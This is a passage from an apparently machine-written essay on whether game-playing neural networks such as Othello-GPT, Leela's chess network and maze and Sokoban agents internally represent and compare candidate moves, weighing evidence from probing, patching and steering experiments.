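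The nearly equal log probabilities support the argument better than any description of the data, because they show what the network learned. Zhang chose random games for the smaller network for this reason, and concluded that it "has no concept of strategies".

The second premise is true but is weak evidence against an internal choice. Something outside the network also selects Leela's final move and a language model's next word from the output probabilities. If this ruled out an internal choice, no network that outputs probabilities could search. But a network can evaluate its options thoroughly and leave only the final selection to something else.

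One could also reject the premise by counting more than the network as part of the system. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a philosophical account of what it takes for a network to understand something, treats Othello-GPT and a fixed procedure for predicting the next move as a single agent. If that procedure includes the random draw of a move, the larger system selects among several moves, but it doesn't evaluate them, so this still isn't search.

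If the procedure always takes the highest-ranked move, tiny differences between the logits decide which move it plays, such as a log probability of −2.01 against −2.02. The larger system would then have a fixed ranking of legal moves, but there is no evidence that the ranking reflects how the moves turn out. It could come entirely from small errors in giving legal moves equal logits.

Even if Othello-GPT doesn't need to choose between moves, it could in principle contain an evaluator as a by-product of training. Training can produce mechanisms that the next prediction doesn't require, as Rofin and colleagues found for discs that don't affect the current legal moves. But as long as the output treats legal moves alike, the evaluations would have no effect on their probabilities, and the legal-move features would still fail the definition. The argument therefore still holds, but it rests mostly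 on the network's even output.

### Checking squares as a kind of search

Othello-GPT has to separate legal moves from illegal ones. For each of the 60 squares, the network in effect checks about 16 patterns and raises that square's logit if it finds one. We could describe this as a search in which the squares are the candidates, the test is whether a move there would trap a disc, and the legal moves are the squares that pass. Legality even depends on a consequence of the move, since a move is legal only if it would flip a disc.

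But on this reply, a legal-move feature would be the result of the test, and the candidates would be the squares before the network had checked them. Even if the reply succeeded, it would show that the network represents options somewhere other than in the legal-move features.

There is also little sign that Othello-GPT's legal-move features stand for options. The neuron for C0's diagonal responds to three facts about the board, and it doesn't need an earlier activation to represent C0 as a candidate move. In this respect the network resembles an image classifier, which scores every label without searching.

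Illegal moves that gain support in early layers and lose it later might be evidence of proposals. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work that applied Othello-GPT's output stage after each layer. It found that legal moves as a group gradually gain support, and that illegal squares next to a disc tended to have higher logits than other illegal squares. Every legal move is next to a disc, but so are many illegal ones. The network may therefore use a simple rule that favours squares next to a disc until it has computed which of them would trap the opponent's discs.

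This could be a proposal followed by a test, or two pieces of evidence about whether C0 is legal. An experiment could distinguish these by removing the early support for C0 in positions where C0's diagonal makes the move legal. If the early support is a proposal, the neurons for the diagonal should stop responding, even though the diagonal is still there. If it is only evidence, they should respond as before, and C0's logit should fall by roughly the amount removed.

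The decision trees can't settle this, because any position with the diagonal pattern also has a disc next to C0, so both signals are present. The neurons' weights are more informative, because Nanda could read the three conditions for one C0 neuron from its input weights. A neuron that also required a proposal would need weights for that too. This makes the evidence explanation more likely, though Nanda wasn't testing for proposals.

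Another reply is that the definition of a candidate representation is too demanding. In everyday English a player's legal moves are their options, so perhaps a move only has to be legal to count. That is a reasonable way to talk about the rules, but it can't support a claim about search. A chess program's move generator lists the legal moves in a position. If being legal were enough, a program that always played the first move on the list would count as considering dozens of options, even though it doesn't consider any.

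### Networks that prefer some legal moves

The no-choice argument doesn't apply to networks trained on games between people who were trying to win. Li and colleagues trained one network on championship games and another on random games. *Word Play for Playing Othello (Reverses)* (2022) reports that GPT-2, an early language model, learned from human games to produce moves that follow common advice, such as not leaving isolated discs next to an open corner.

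A network can acquire such preferences without evaluating any moves. It might simply learn how often experts play each move after a given sequence, in which case it would store the results of the experts' evaluations.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) reports relevant experiments on both of Li and colleagues' networks. If a network evaluates moves by their consequences, its evaluations should depend on the board and not on the order of moves that led to it. The researchers therefore took pairs of openings that reach the same board. They sampled 30 continuations from the network after one opening, using only moves with a probability above 1%, and checked whether every move also had a probability above 1% after the other opening. The pair failed if any move did not. In another experiment, they replaced some of the network's moves with different legal moves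 and recorded how often it still completed a legal game.

| | Trained on random games | Trained on championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Games in training | 20 million | about 112,000 |
| Top-ranked move is illegal | 0.01% | 5.17% |
| Lowest error of board probes with a hidden layer | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| Pairs of openings that passed | 98% | 0% |
| Legal games after replacing 10% of moves at random | 97% | 5% |
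| Legal games after replacing 10% of moves with the network's lowest-ranked legal move | 99% | 1% |

The last row is the most relevant to rejected options. A player who had considered a move and rejected it would have some idea of what comes next. When forced to play its lowest-ranked legal moves, the championship network hardly ever finished the game legally. This suggests it ranked those moves low because experts rarely play them, rather than because it had worked out what they lead to.

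The comparison isn't entirely fair to the championship network. It had about 180 times fewer training games, so its problems may come from a shortage of data rather than from having preferences. The test with paired openings is also harder for a network with preferences, because it gives many legal moves a probability close to the 1% threshold, and a slight change can push one of them below it. A network that spreads its probability evenly over the legal moves usually gives each of them far more than 1%. Preferences might also reasonably depend on the order of moves, because the opening gives clues about who is playing. But none of this explains why the network so often makes illegal moves after a replacement.

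The championship network might still evaluate moves in familiar positions. Testing this would require identifying its legal-move features and checking whether later layers adjust them according to, say, the danger of losing a corner. Singh and colleagues, Nanda, and Zhang all studied networks trained on random games, so their results don't show whether this network does.

Training a network to win puts more pressure on it to evaluate moves. *OLIVAW* (2021) describes an Othello program that learned from about 50,000 games against itself. It beat a national champion and Edax, the strongest open-source Othello engine, but lost to a former world champion. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) explains that the program's network takes the board as input and outputs a probability for each move and a value for the position. A tree search then runs 100, 200 or 400 simulations before the program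 selects a move. The search adds random noise to the network's probabilities for the first move of the search, so it sometimes explores moves to which the network gave a low probability.

The program as a whole evaluates candidate moves by their consequences, but it keeps those candidates in a search tree outside the network. The network's value output scores one position at a time, so the search compares two moves by playing out each one and having the network score the resulting positions. This comparison doesn't show whether the network also represents candidate moves within a single pass.

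### Two networks with the same features

Two hypothetical Othello networks, A and B, are identical up to and including their legal-move features. Network A sends these features straight to the output, as Othello-GPT seems to do. Network B has extra layers that estimate how each legal move would turn out and adjust that move's logit.

Suppose there are three legal moves. Network A gives each a probability of one third. In network B, the extra layers add 2 to the logit of a move that takes a corner, leave a quiet move unchanged, and subtract 2 from a move that gives a corner away. Network B plays the three moves with probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 1.6%.

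A probe on the legal-move features would give the same results in both networks, because the same computation produces the features, with the same errors about legality. But only network B evaluates the moves these features mark and uses the results to set the moves' probabilities. Under the definition, the features can therefore be candidate representations in B but not in A, since this depends on how the network uses them.

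Adding layers to the end of a network can't change the activations that come before them, but it can change whether features in those activations serve as candidates. The features track legality in both networks, so they keep their descriptive content. Being a candidate is a further role that this content can play. Similarly, a list of names can be an attendance register or a ballot paper, depending on what people do with it. Content still limits which roles are possible. A feature for the total number of discs on the board couldn't be a candidate in either network, because it doesn't single out a move.

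The description of network B must also specify how it uses the legal-move features. Its extra layers might evaluate only the moves these features mark. Or they might score all 60 squares directly from the represented board and use the features only to block illegal moves. In that case the features would still be state features, even though B evaluates its moves. A researcher could distinguish these designs by turning on the feature for an illegal square. If the features determine which moves B evaluates, this should create a score for that square. If they only filter moves, the score should already exist, and the edit should only let it through to the output.

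Researchers could build something like network B by freezing Othello-GPT's weights and training extra layers on top to win games. The legal-move features would not change, so any new signs of evaluation or competition would have to come from the added layers. These layers might learn to ignore the legal-move features and use only the board state. Researchers could check this by ablating the legal-move features and seeing whether the scores for legal moves change.

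## Threats, future moves and rival lines in a chess network

Leela's chess network is a better place to look for candidate moves than Othello-GPT, which gains nothing by preferring one legal move to another. Most legal moves in a chess position are poor, and training rewards Leela's network for matching the choices of a strong search.

### What the architecture supplies

Leela's network receives as input much of the information that Othello-GPT has to reconstruct. In the version that Jenner and colleagues studied, the input for each square includes 12 numbers that mark which piece stands there and whether it belongs to the player about to move. Each square also has a fixed code of 64 numbers that marks which other squares some piece could reach from it in one move, so the network has information about how pieces move before its first layer.

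The network doesn't have to learn which moves are legal either, because a fixed step after the last layer rules out the illegal ones. It may still learn something like legal-move features, since the squares a piece can reach matter for tactics, but its output doesn't depend on them the way Othello-GPT's does.

From the final activations at each square, the output stage computes one vector, q, for moves that start there and another, k, for moves that end there. The logit of a move from square s to square t is

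z(s, t) = q(s) · k(t).

A separate value output uses the same final activations to estimate the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

The formula for each move's logit doesn't use any other move's logit. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) makes a similar point about Maia, a network that predicts human moves, where a move's logit has meaning regardless of the status of the alternatives. If Leela's network compares moves before the final formula turns logits into probabilities, it has to do so within its 15 layers. Comparing moves that involve different squares would need attention, the only part of a layer that carries information between squares.

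Attention in these networks suits the geometry of chess. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the architecture behind current Leela networks, in which each attention score is the sum of two parts. One compares the contents of two squares, and the other depends on their positions and on the board as a whole. In one example with a white rook on c1, the content part highlights important pieces, the positional part highlights squares a rook's move away, and together they direct attention to a pinned black knight on c5. The older network that Jenner and colleagues studied has a similar component.

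### Piece movement, threats and king safety

Each layer of the older network has 24 attention heads, each of which carries information between squares in its own pattern. Jenner and colleagues inspected these patterns and found 22 heads that connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishops and 29 for rooks. Together these piece-movement heads make up more than a fifth of the network's 360 heads.

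A piece-movement head on its own isn't a candidate representation, because it describes the geometry of how a piece moves. A knight head can connect g6 with e5, e7, f4, f8, h4 and h8, but the connection doesn't single out any of those moves or depend on whether any of them is good.

The head can still be useful for look-ahead. If a knight is already on g6, the head can bring information to that square about the pieces the knight attacks. If the knight is elsewhere but the activations at g6 encode that it might move there, the same head can connect g6 with the squares the knight would attack from it. The network can therefore use the same connections for the present board and later ones. Any candidate move would have to be represented in the activations that the head carries.

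In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked at what such activations contain. They approximated each layer of a newer Leela network with sparse features, only a few of which are active at a time, and wrote rules to check what each feature responds to. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit the rule, and recall is the share of cases fitting the rule that activate the feature. The last column of the table applies the definitions of state features and commitment signals to some of their examples.

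| The feature is active on | Precision | Recall | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent's knights | 100% | 100% | State feature |
| Squares that the player's knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% | State feature |
| Squares where the opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% | State feature |
| Squares where the player's queen or rook can give check | 64.5% | 75.2% | State feature that describes a possible move |
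| Every square, when the network rates the player's position very highly | 89.9% | 41.6% | Value of the whole position |
| The square where the network's top-ranked move lands | 99.2% | 78.7% | Commitment signal |

The feature for possible checks resembles a legal-move feature but also encodes one consequence of the move. An observer can verify from the board that a queen could give check from a certain square, so the feature describes the state. It would also represent a candidate action if later layers evaluated that particular check and sometimes rejected it, but a rule for when the feature is active isn't enough to show that they do.

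The feature for the top-ranked move is easier to classify. It is almost never active on any square except the one where that move lands, so it seems to mark only that move. A candidate representation should also be active for some lower-ranked moves.

King safety also describes the position. Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine from 2016, computes it with a hand-written formula based on factors such as which pieces attack squares near the king and which pawns shelter it. Its threat score covers undefended pieces and possible attacks. Like the feature in the threatened-piece example, neither score singles out a move.

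### A move two turns ahead

Jenner and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that Leela's network uses information about later moves. They count each player's turn as a move, so in the running puzzle knight to g6 is the first move, the pawn capture is the second, and rook to h4 is the third.

They wanted positions that Leela's network couldn't easily solve from the look of the board. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line. They kept those in which a much smaller network gave none of the player's moves in the line a probability above 10%, while Leela's network gave each of them at least 50%. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

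Patching needs a second, altered board for each puzzle, and the choice of alteration determines what the experiment can detect. If a new black pawn simply attacked g6, for example, even a crude heuristic would notice that knight to g6 had become worse. Jenner and colleagues therefore searched for alterations that matter for less obvious reasons:

1. They generated a few hundred boards per puzzle by adding or removing one pawn, or moving one other piece to an empty square.
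2. They kept boards on which Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10%.
3. They discarded boards on which the small network also turned against the move, and boards that greatly improved the player's position.
4. From the rest, they chose the board that changed the small network's policy least.

They then patched one square at a time and measured the log odds of the best move, log(p / (1 − p)). In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The strongest effect in each puzzle from any other square, leaving out the altered square and the square where the first move lands, averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

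The network also seems to use the geometry of the piece that will arrive on the third-move square. In puzzles with longer lines, Jenner and colleagues cut the connections out of that square in the heads for the relevant piece. If a rook will arrive on h4, for example, they cut the rook heads' connections from h4 to every square except the rook's current one. This lowered the log odds of the best move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Cutting connections in heads for other pieces, or from a random square, had little effect.

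Head 12 in layer 12 often carries information from the third-move square back to the first-move square, where it can affect the logit. In 29.8% of puzzles, this connection was the strongest of the head's 4,096. Setting the connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and typically lowered them far more than removing the other 4,095 connections together.

Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to identify the third move. It scores every square y as a possible landing square for that move by comparing the activations h(y) with those at the first move's landing square, t₁:

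score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(t₁)) + c.

U, V and c are learned, and the highest score gives the prediction. The probe was right in 92% of test puzzles when applied after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so most of the probe's accuracy must come from what the network learned in training.

Together, these results are strong evidence of look-ahead. In the running puzzle, rook to h4 isn't mate until the pawn has captured on g6, so its importance depends on moves that nobody has played yet. A feature describing only current attacks on h4 would not explain why information there supports a knight move to another square.

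These results are much weaker evidence that the network represents a candidate it could reject. The network solves every puzzle in the set, and the probe requires the square where the first move lands, which the researchers take from the network's own output. The third move could therefore belong to a line the network is still evaluating, or it could be a forecast of what follows a move the network has already selected. Jenner and colleagues state that they studied a single line in each position and did not test whether the network compares lines, which they would call search.

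The evidence is also strongest for puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. These make up 83% of the puzzles. In the other 17%, the effects were generally much weaker, and cutting the single connection in head 12 had less effect than cutting all the others.

The probe's design suggests that it could be used to look for rejected lines. A researcher could give it the landing square of the network's second-choice move and check whether it predicts the best follow-up to that move. A correct prediction would suggest that the network represents the continuation of a move it doesn't play.

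### Two lines in one position

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used the same network to study positions with two promising lines. To qualify, a puzzle needed two first moves to which the network gave a probability of at least 30% each, and every later move in both lines had to get at least 70%. The first and third moves of both lines had to land on four different squares, neither move order could be obvious to a weaker network, and the main line couldn't end in mate. Out of about four million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified.

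Cruz chose altered boards that spoil both lines, A and B, then patched the squares of one line and measured the odds of the other line's first move. Patching the square where B's first move lands consistently raised the odds of A's first move, and vice versa. Patching the landing square of B's third move often had the same effect on A. The network therefore seems to use information about how each line continues, including a line it may not play.

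This comes closer to the test for rejected options than a single solved line does, because both lines affect the output in the same position. But the rise in A's odds doesn't show that the lines compete inside the network. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 45% and all other moves share the remaining 10%. If patching lowers B's logit by 1 and leaves every other logit alone, the output formula gives:

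| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 45% | 63% |
| Probability of B | 45% | 23% |
| Log odds of A | −0.20 | 0.53 |

A's log odds rise by 0.73 although its logit hasn't changed. We would expect this result if the third-move square of line B supports only B's first move. Evidence of competition would have to come from A's raw logit or the activations that produce it.

Other evidence suggests that the network mostly processes the lines separately. In Cruz's two-line puzzles, head 12 of layer 12 carried information from the third move of each line to the first move of the same line, with no significant connections between lines. Some handcrafted puzzles with two different mates showed connections across lines, but Cruz found no such puzzles in the Lichess collection, so similar puzzles may have been rare in the network's training data.

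Lin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the newer Leela network. For each of several moves, they removed features one at a time to see which affected the move's probability, then traced how those features affect one another. They found that the pathways for different moves are highly parallel. Their measure should tend to make the pathways overlap, because a feature that only supports a rival can also affect a move's probability. The choice of measure is therefore unlikely to explain the separation.

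In one example from Lin and colleagues, state features contribute to the score of a particular move. White can mate at once by taking on h7 with the queen, but the network gives that move 28.8%, behind a pawn capture on g7 at 35.8% and just ahead of a queen capture on d7 at 26.1%. Support for the mating move depends partly on information about a white bishop on d3, which attention carries across the board. The network also accounts for a defending black rook on f7. According to Lin and colleagues, the network fails to prefer the mate because it puts too much weight on defensive tasks involving White's pawn on g2.

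The bishop's control of a square and the rook's defence are facts about the board, but here they affect how strongly the network supports one specific move. This fits a network that scores several moves in parallel and compares them only in the output formula. It could still meet the definition of internal search if it represents each move before scoring it. If facts about the board feed directly into each move's logit, the moves have scores but no earlier candidate representations, as in Othello-GPT.

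Cruz lists a related limitation, that the experiments can't determine whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching. For example, head 12 responds most when two consecutive moves land on one square and the next move lands elsewhere, and it responds to this arrangement at different points in a line. Cruz sees this as a general mechanism for handling future moves. But the network might instead have learned that a sacrifice on one square often works when a rook can reach another, and it could use this pattern without calculating the position after each move. Two such patterns could occur in the same position and support different first moves.

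Results on longer lines don't show whether the network calculates each position in turn or relies on a collection of learned patterns. Cruz found that patching the landing square of the fifth move often has an effect, and that its size depends on how the squares in the line coincide. The effect for the seventh move was small, and a probe for that move did only slightly better on the trained network than on an untrained one. A network that calculated might lose accuracy with distance, but so might one that relied on learned patterns, since long patterns are rarer in training.

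Pattern matching wouldn't rule out candidate representations, though, since a learned pattern can evaluate a move as a chess engine's heuristics do.

The data also limit what Cruz's experiments can show. Cruz reports patching results for four groups of puzzles, containing 36, 111, 49 and 71 positions. In half to two-thirds of the puzzles, the network had a noticeable preference for one line. All of the puzzles have two moves that the network rates highly, so they provide little evidence about whether the network represents a tempting move, evaluates it and drops it to a low probability.

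### Correct moves that disappear

Sandmann and colleagues found many positions in which the network's support for a winning move rises in the middle layers and falls before the output. They read the policy after a given layer, such as layer 8, by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero, keeping those layers' rescaling steps, and running the normal output stage. This method, known as the logit lens, needs no trained probe.

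These middle-layer policies play meaningful chess, but not very well. In a tournament between them, the policy after layer 5 had a rating of 993, the policy after layer 10 had 1082, and the policy after layer 13, the second-to-last layer, had 1670. The full network had 2268. The ranking of moves changes greatly across the layers and has little in common with the final ranking until about layer 12.

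The mate-in-two puzzle with the knight sacrifice shows how irregular these changes can be. The sacrifice already ranked first after layers 6 to 8, although selected layers give the impression that it comes first only at the end. A losing queen check overtook it after layers 9 and 10, the sacrifice recovered after layer 11, and a quiet rook move led with 52% after layer 12. The sacrifice then rose to 49% after layer 13 and 88% in the output.

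In other puzzles, the correct first move ranks first after some middle layer but no longer does in the output. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 such puzzles, using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues. They required the full network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves after the earlier ones had been played, so that the network could follow the winning line once it had begun. The same rules gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

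Most of the overridden solutions are aggressive. Of these puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and 45.6% end in checkmate. In 68.3%, the network replaces the solution with a quiet move, one that neither captures a piece nor gives check.

Look-ahead still occurs in these puzzles. Patching the third-move square reduces the odds of the correct move, and probes predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues also cut the connection that carries information from the third-move square to the first-move square in head 12 of layer 12. They tested 2,068 overridden puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move ranked first after layer 13. The correct move lost first place in 29.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 connections instead. At least some of the middle-layer solutions therefore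 depend on information about later moves.

To find out why the later layers override the solutions, Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish 8's scores for concepts such as king safety and threats. For each move m, they computed the change Δc(m) that the move makes to a concept's score. They then averaged these changes using the move probabilities p(m) from a given layer:

preference = Σ p(m) Δc(m).

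For example, suppose a sacrifice lowers the player's king safety by 0.4 and a quiet move raises it by 0.2. A layer that gives the sacrifice 60% probability and the quiet move 40% has a preference of −0.16. If a later layer changes these to 20% and 80%, the preference becomes +0.08. The measure describes which moves a layer gives more probability, so it doesn't locate a feature for king safety in the activations.

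Over 10,000 positions from computer games, the late layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's king and reduce the opponent's threats. They put less emphasis on creating threats and exposing the opponent's king. To test whether this shift causes the overrides, Sandmann and colleagues computed a direction v in the activations that increases the network's preference for a concept, and changed the activations h at every square to

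h′ = h + αnv,

where n is the average size of the activations at that layer and α sets the strength. A negative α steers the network against the concept.

Steering against the reduction of opponent threats at layer 13 worked best. It recovered 71.7% of the overridden puzzles, none of which the researchers had used to choose the setting. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 no longer solved. Random directions gave much smaller gains, even at their best strength.

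Steering might work simply by making the network more aggressive, since the correct first move in 98.3% of the overridden puzzles is a check, a capture or a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues tested this possibility by measuring how well each concept distinguishes such moves from quiet ones. Concepts that distinguished them better also tended to steer better, but three of the four safety concepts steered better than this relationship predicted.

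Still, with the same steering, the network solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved without it, so in those cases the steering can't have restored a move that previously ranked first. The steering results are good evidence that a preference for safe play often keeps the network from choosing a winning move, but weaker evidence that the network first evaluates the winning move and then rejects it.

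Sandmann and colleagues tested the overridden puzzles with the search that generates training targets. It gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the fault doesn't lie in what training rewards. The network probably learned a preference that works in ordinary games and applied it to rare positions where that preference fails.

### A rejected candidate or an interim output

An overridden solution, where the network favors one move in its middle layers and then plays another, is not necessarily a rejected candidate. The middle-layer policy exists only because researchers ran the output stage early, and the later layers may revise the logits without comparing any moves.

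The middle layers may also find some solutions by luck. They favour threats and attacks on the king, so they should often rank the right move first in puzzles with aggressive solutions. Luck can't explain every case, because Sandmann and colleagues' experiment with head 12 found that support for the solution sometimes depended on the third-move square. The experiment doesn't show that the later layers evaluate the solution as an option.

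The location of the override in the network makes a fresh evaluation less likely. In 63.4% of the overridden puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention component. The only remaining component transforms the activations at each square separately, so it can't gather new information about what would happen elsewhere on the board. It could still apply a general preference for safe moves, or the result of an evaluation that earlier attention had already brought to the square.

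The value output gives another reason for doubt. If the network had evaluated the winning move correctly, we might expect it to rate the position as good, but its average estimate of the chance of winning was only 21.6% before the correct move and 75.6% after it. The first figure is close to the 23.0% that Sandmann and colleagues obtained by averaging the estimates after every legal move, weighted by the network's own policy. Information about the third move therefore appears to support the first move without making the network rate the position as winning. This isn't conclusive, because the value output uses the final activations, and a reading from layer 13 might give a higher estimate.

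However, the late layers don't suppress all sacrifices. Many of the puzzles the network solves involve one, and in the mate-in-two example the last layer raised the knight sacrifice from 49% to 88%. Something in the network distinguishes the sacrifices it keeps from those it drops. If this depends on what each sacrifice would lead to, the network is evaluating them, even if it sometimes rejects a good one, as a search can when its evaluation is wrong.

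The overridden moves therefore meet part of the definition of a candidate representation, because the network supports one specific move and sometimes plays another. But researchers haven't shown that a later computation takes the represented move as input and evaluates it, so "interim output" is the safer description until they do.

To help explain why the last layer lowers a sacrifice's logit, a researcher could remove the support for the move after layer 13 and measure how much of the reduction remains, allowing for the rescaling of activations. If the last layer is suppressing a represented candidate, most of the reduction should disappear along with the candidate. If it is applying a general bias toward safe play, the reduction should stay about the same.

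The other experiment would use pairs of positions that differ only far from the square where the piece lands, so that the same sacrifice works in one and fails in the other. An evaluation of consequences should lower the move's logit much more when the sacrifice fails, while a preference based only on the type of move should lower it by a similar amount in both positions.

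## Goal proximity and competing routes in maze and Sokoban agents

In Leela's network, a middle layer may favour a sacrifice that the last layer no longer favours, and it is hard to tell whether the layers in between evaluated it. Mazes and Sokoban levels make this easier to study. A route is a line of squares, and the networks that play these games keep activations in grids that match the board, so researchers can see where a route starts, how it grows and where it disappears.

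### A goal that researchers can move

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that guides a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse sometimes finds it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner instead.

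About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid laid over the maze. Eleven of these channels have high values where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues chose a spot with no cheese and set the activation there to a high value in one of these eleven channels, changing only one of the layer's 32,768 activations. The mouse often walked to that spot and ignored the real cheese.

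The channels changed by this edit depend mainly on where the cheese is. A route would also depend on the walls of the maze, so the edit does not insert one. The researchers showed that the channels depend mainly on the cheese by replacing the activations of all 11 with activations from another maze. At the junction where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner, the most likely action changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in different places. If the channels had stored a route, activations from a maze with different walls should have disrupted the mouse's behaviour even when the cheese was in the same place.

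The mazes also contain no loops, so there is only one direct path between any two squares. Later layers can compute that path from the walls and the goal's location without comparing routes. The cheese channels are state features because an observer can check where the cheese is without knowing what the mouse will do. The edit steers the mouse by giving later layers a false description of the maze.

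The steering is also weaker than individual examples suggest. Mini and colleagues measured it by taking the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ of the n actions along the direct path to a square and computing their geometric mean:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

In 13-by-13 mazes, the mouse's probability of making the correct move at each step toward the target square averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. At 0.647 per step, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only 1.3% of the time. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese.

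The mouse might still choose by comparing the cheese with the corner. Mini and colleagues used three distances in the maze to predict whether it would reach the cheese, with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after they accounted for the number of steps. This is easier to explain if seeing cheese nearby triggers an approach than if the network compares route lengths.

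Another edit supports this reading. The researchers computed the difference that the presence of cheese makes to the activations. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If the difference represented an option competing with the corner, adding it should probably have made the mouse more likely to choose that option. Adding it gives the later layers no new information if it represents the presence of cheese.

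### From a location to a direction

Activations in later layers of the same network are closer to actions. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* compares two mazes that differ by one wall, so that the way to the cheese is up in the first and right in the second. The activations of one channel in the last convolutional layer added up to 36.7 in the first maze and 1.9 in the second.

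This channel makes the mouse more likely to go up even when the cheese is elsewhere. In mazes with the cheese outside the training area, the mouse went up about 95% of the time when the total at the junction was above 30, although this usually led away from the cheese. When the cheese was in the bottom-right corner, setting the channel to zero raised the mouse's success rate at finding it from 40% to 52%.

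The post suggests that many such channels each make a direction more likely, and the final layers add up these effects. If so, channels for "up" and "right" could both be active at a junction, though the agent would move in only one direction. Their activations would represent candidate actions only if a later computation evaluated where each direction leads, and adding up the effects doesn't do that.

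*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes an attempt to find a comparison between targets in a similar agent. In training, the agent had to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before reaching a gem. In a test maze without locks, it could go straight to any of them, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding the same number to every activation in one layer made it take the green key first in up to 94% of trials.

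The researchers hoped to see how the agent chooses between targets, but found a strong bias towards the training order and no dynamic comparison of targets. Activations were strongly negative around places the agent still had to visit, and rose towards zero as it collected the keys. Raising all the activations probably made the maze look like a later stage of the game. Probes on the third convolutional layer identified the current target with 99% accuracy but the direction of travel with only 64%, so the network seems to identify its target before it computes how to reach it. A feature for the current target can therefore steer the agent without representing a route.

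### Routes in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, an agent has to push four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight board. It can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent often has several ways to push a box to a target and several ways to match boxes with targets.

DRC, the recurrent agent that Bush and colleagues studied, has three layers and runs through them three times before each action. Each run is called a tick. The activations carry over between ticks and between actions, so the network can work on a route before it moves and keep the route while following it. Most of the computation at a square uses only that square and its eight neighbours, so information spreads across the board gradually.

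Bush and colleagues drew their probes' predictions of agent moves and box pushes as arrows, which tended to form connected paths from boxes to targets. The baseline probes on the raw input improved greatly when they read nine squares instead of one, but the probes on DRC's activations barely improved. The network therefore seems to store each piece of a route at the square where it applies.

The routes seem to improve with extra computation. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 more ticks, and the probes' predictions became more accurate over those ticks. The predictions were scored against what the agent later did, so accuracy would also rise if the network were settling on a poor route. But a second result suggests that the routes do get better. Across versions of the network saved during training, those whose routes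 the probes could read more accurately also tended to solve more additional levels when given extra ticks.

Bush and colleagues also tested the network on boards with boxes and targets but no agent. Routes between boxes and targets still formed, although in some levels they later vanished for unknown reasons. These routes can't be forecasts of the agent's behaviour, because there was no agent. But they might describe the board, because an observer can check whether a path from a box to a target is open.

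Changes of route are better evidence of rejected options. In one level, the first route took a box down a corridor, where the box would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Within a few ticks, a longer route that avoided the corridor replaced it. In other levels, two boxes had routes to the same target until one route switched to a different target. These are handpicked examples from specially designed levels, but they show specific routes that appear and are then replaced by others.

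### Forcing the longer route

To test whether the agent uses these routes, Bush and colleagues designed levels with two paths, one short and one long. In some levels, the agent could take either path to the part of the board with the boxes and targets. In others, it could push a box to a target along either path. The agent normally chose the short path.

The intervention had two parts. At every step, the researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route. They also added the weights for a direction at the start of the long route, until the agent made that first move or push. Each experiment used 200 levels, made from 25 designs in eight orientations. An attempt counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route:

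| Layer edited | Agent takes long route | Same, with random probe | Box takes long route | Same, with random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random probes varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, but the trained probes did much better on average in every layer. The arrows that the probes read from the network also switched to the long route, so the edits seem to have changed the plan as well as the next move.

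These results establish that the agent uses the activations, but the edits might work by giving the network a wrong description of the board. Adding "never" along the short route could act like a row of false walls and lead the network to choose the long route, much as the mouse walks to cheese that isn't there. Ruling this out requires knowing how the network builds its routes.

Bush and colleagues had a partial answer. They noticed that routes seemed to grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time. This pattern is easy to miss, and the AI agents that Du and Chung asked to study a Sokoban network did not find it.

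### How path channels build a route

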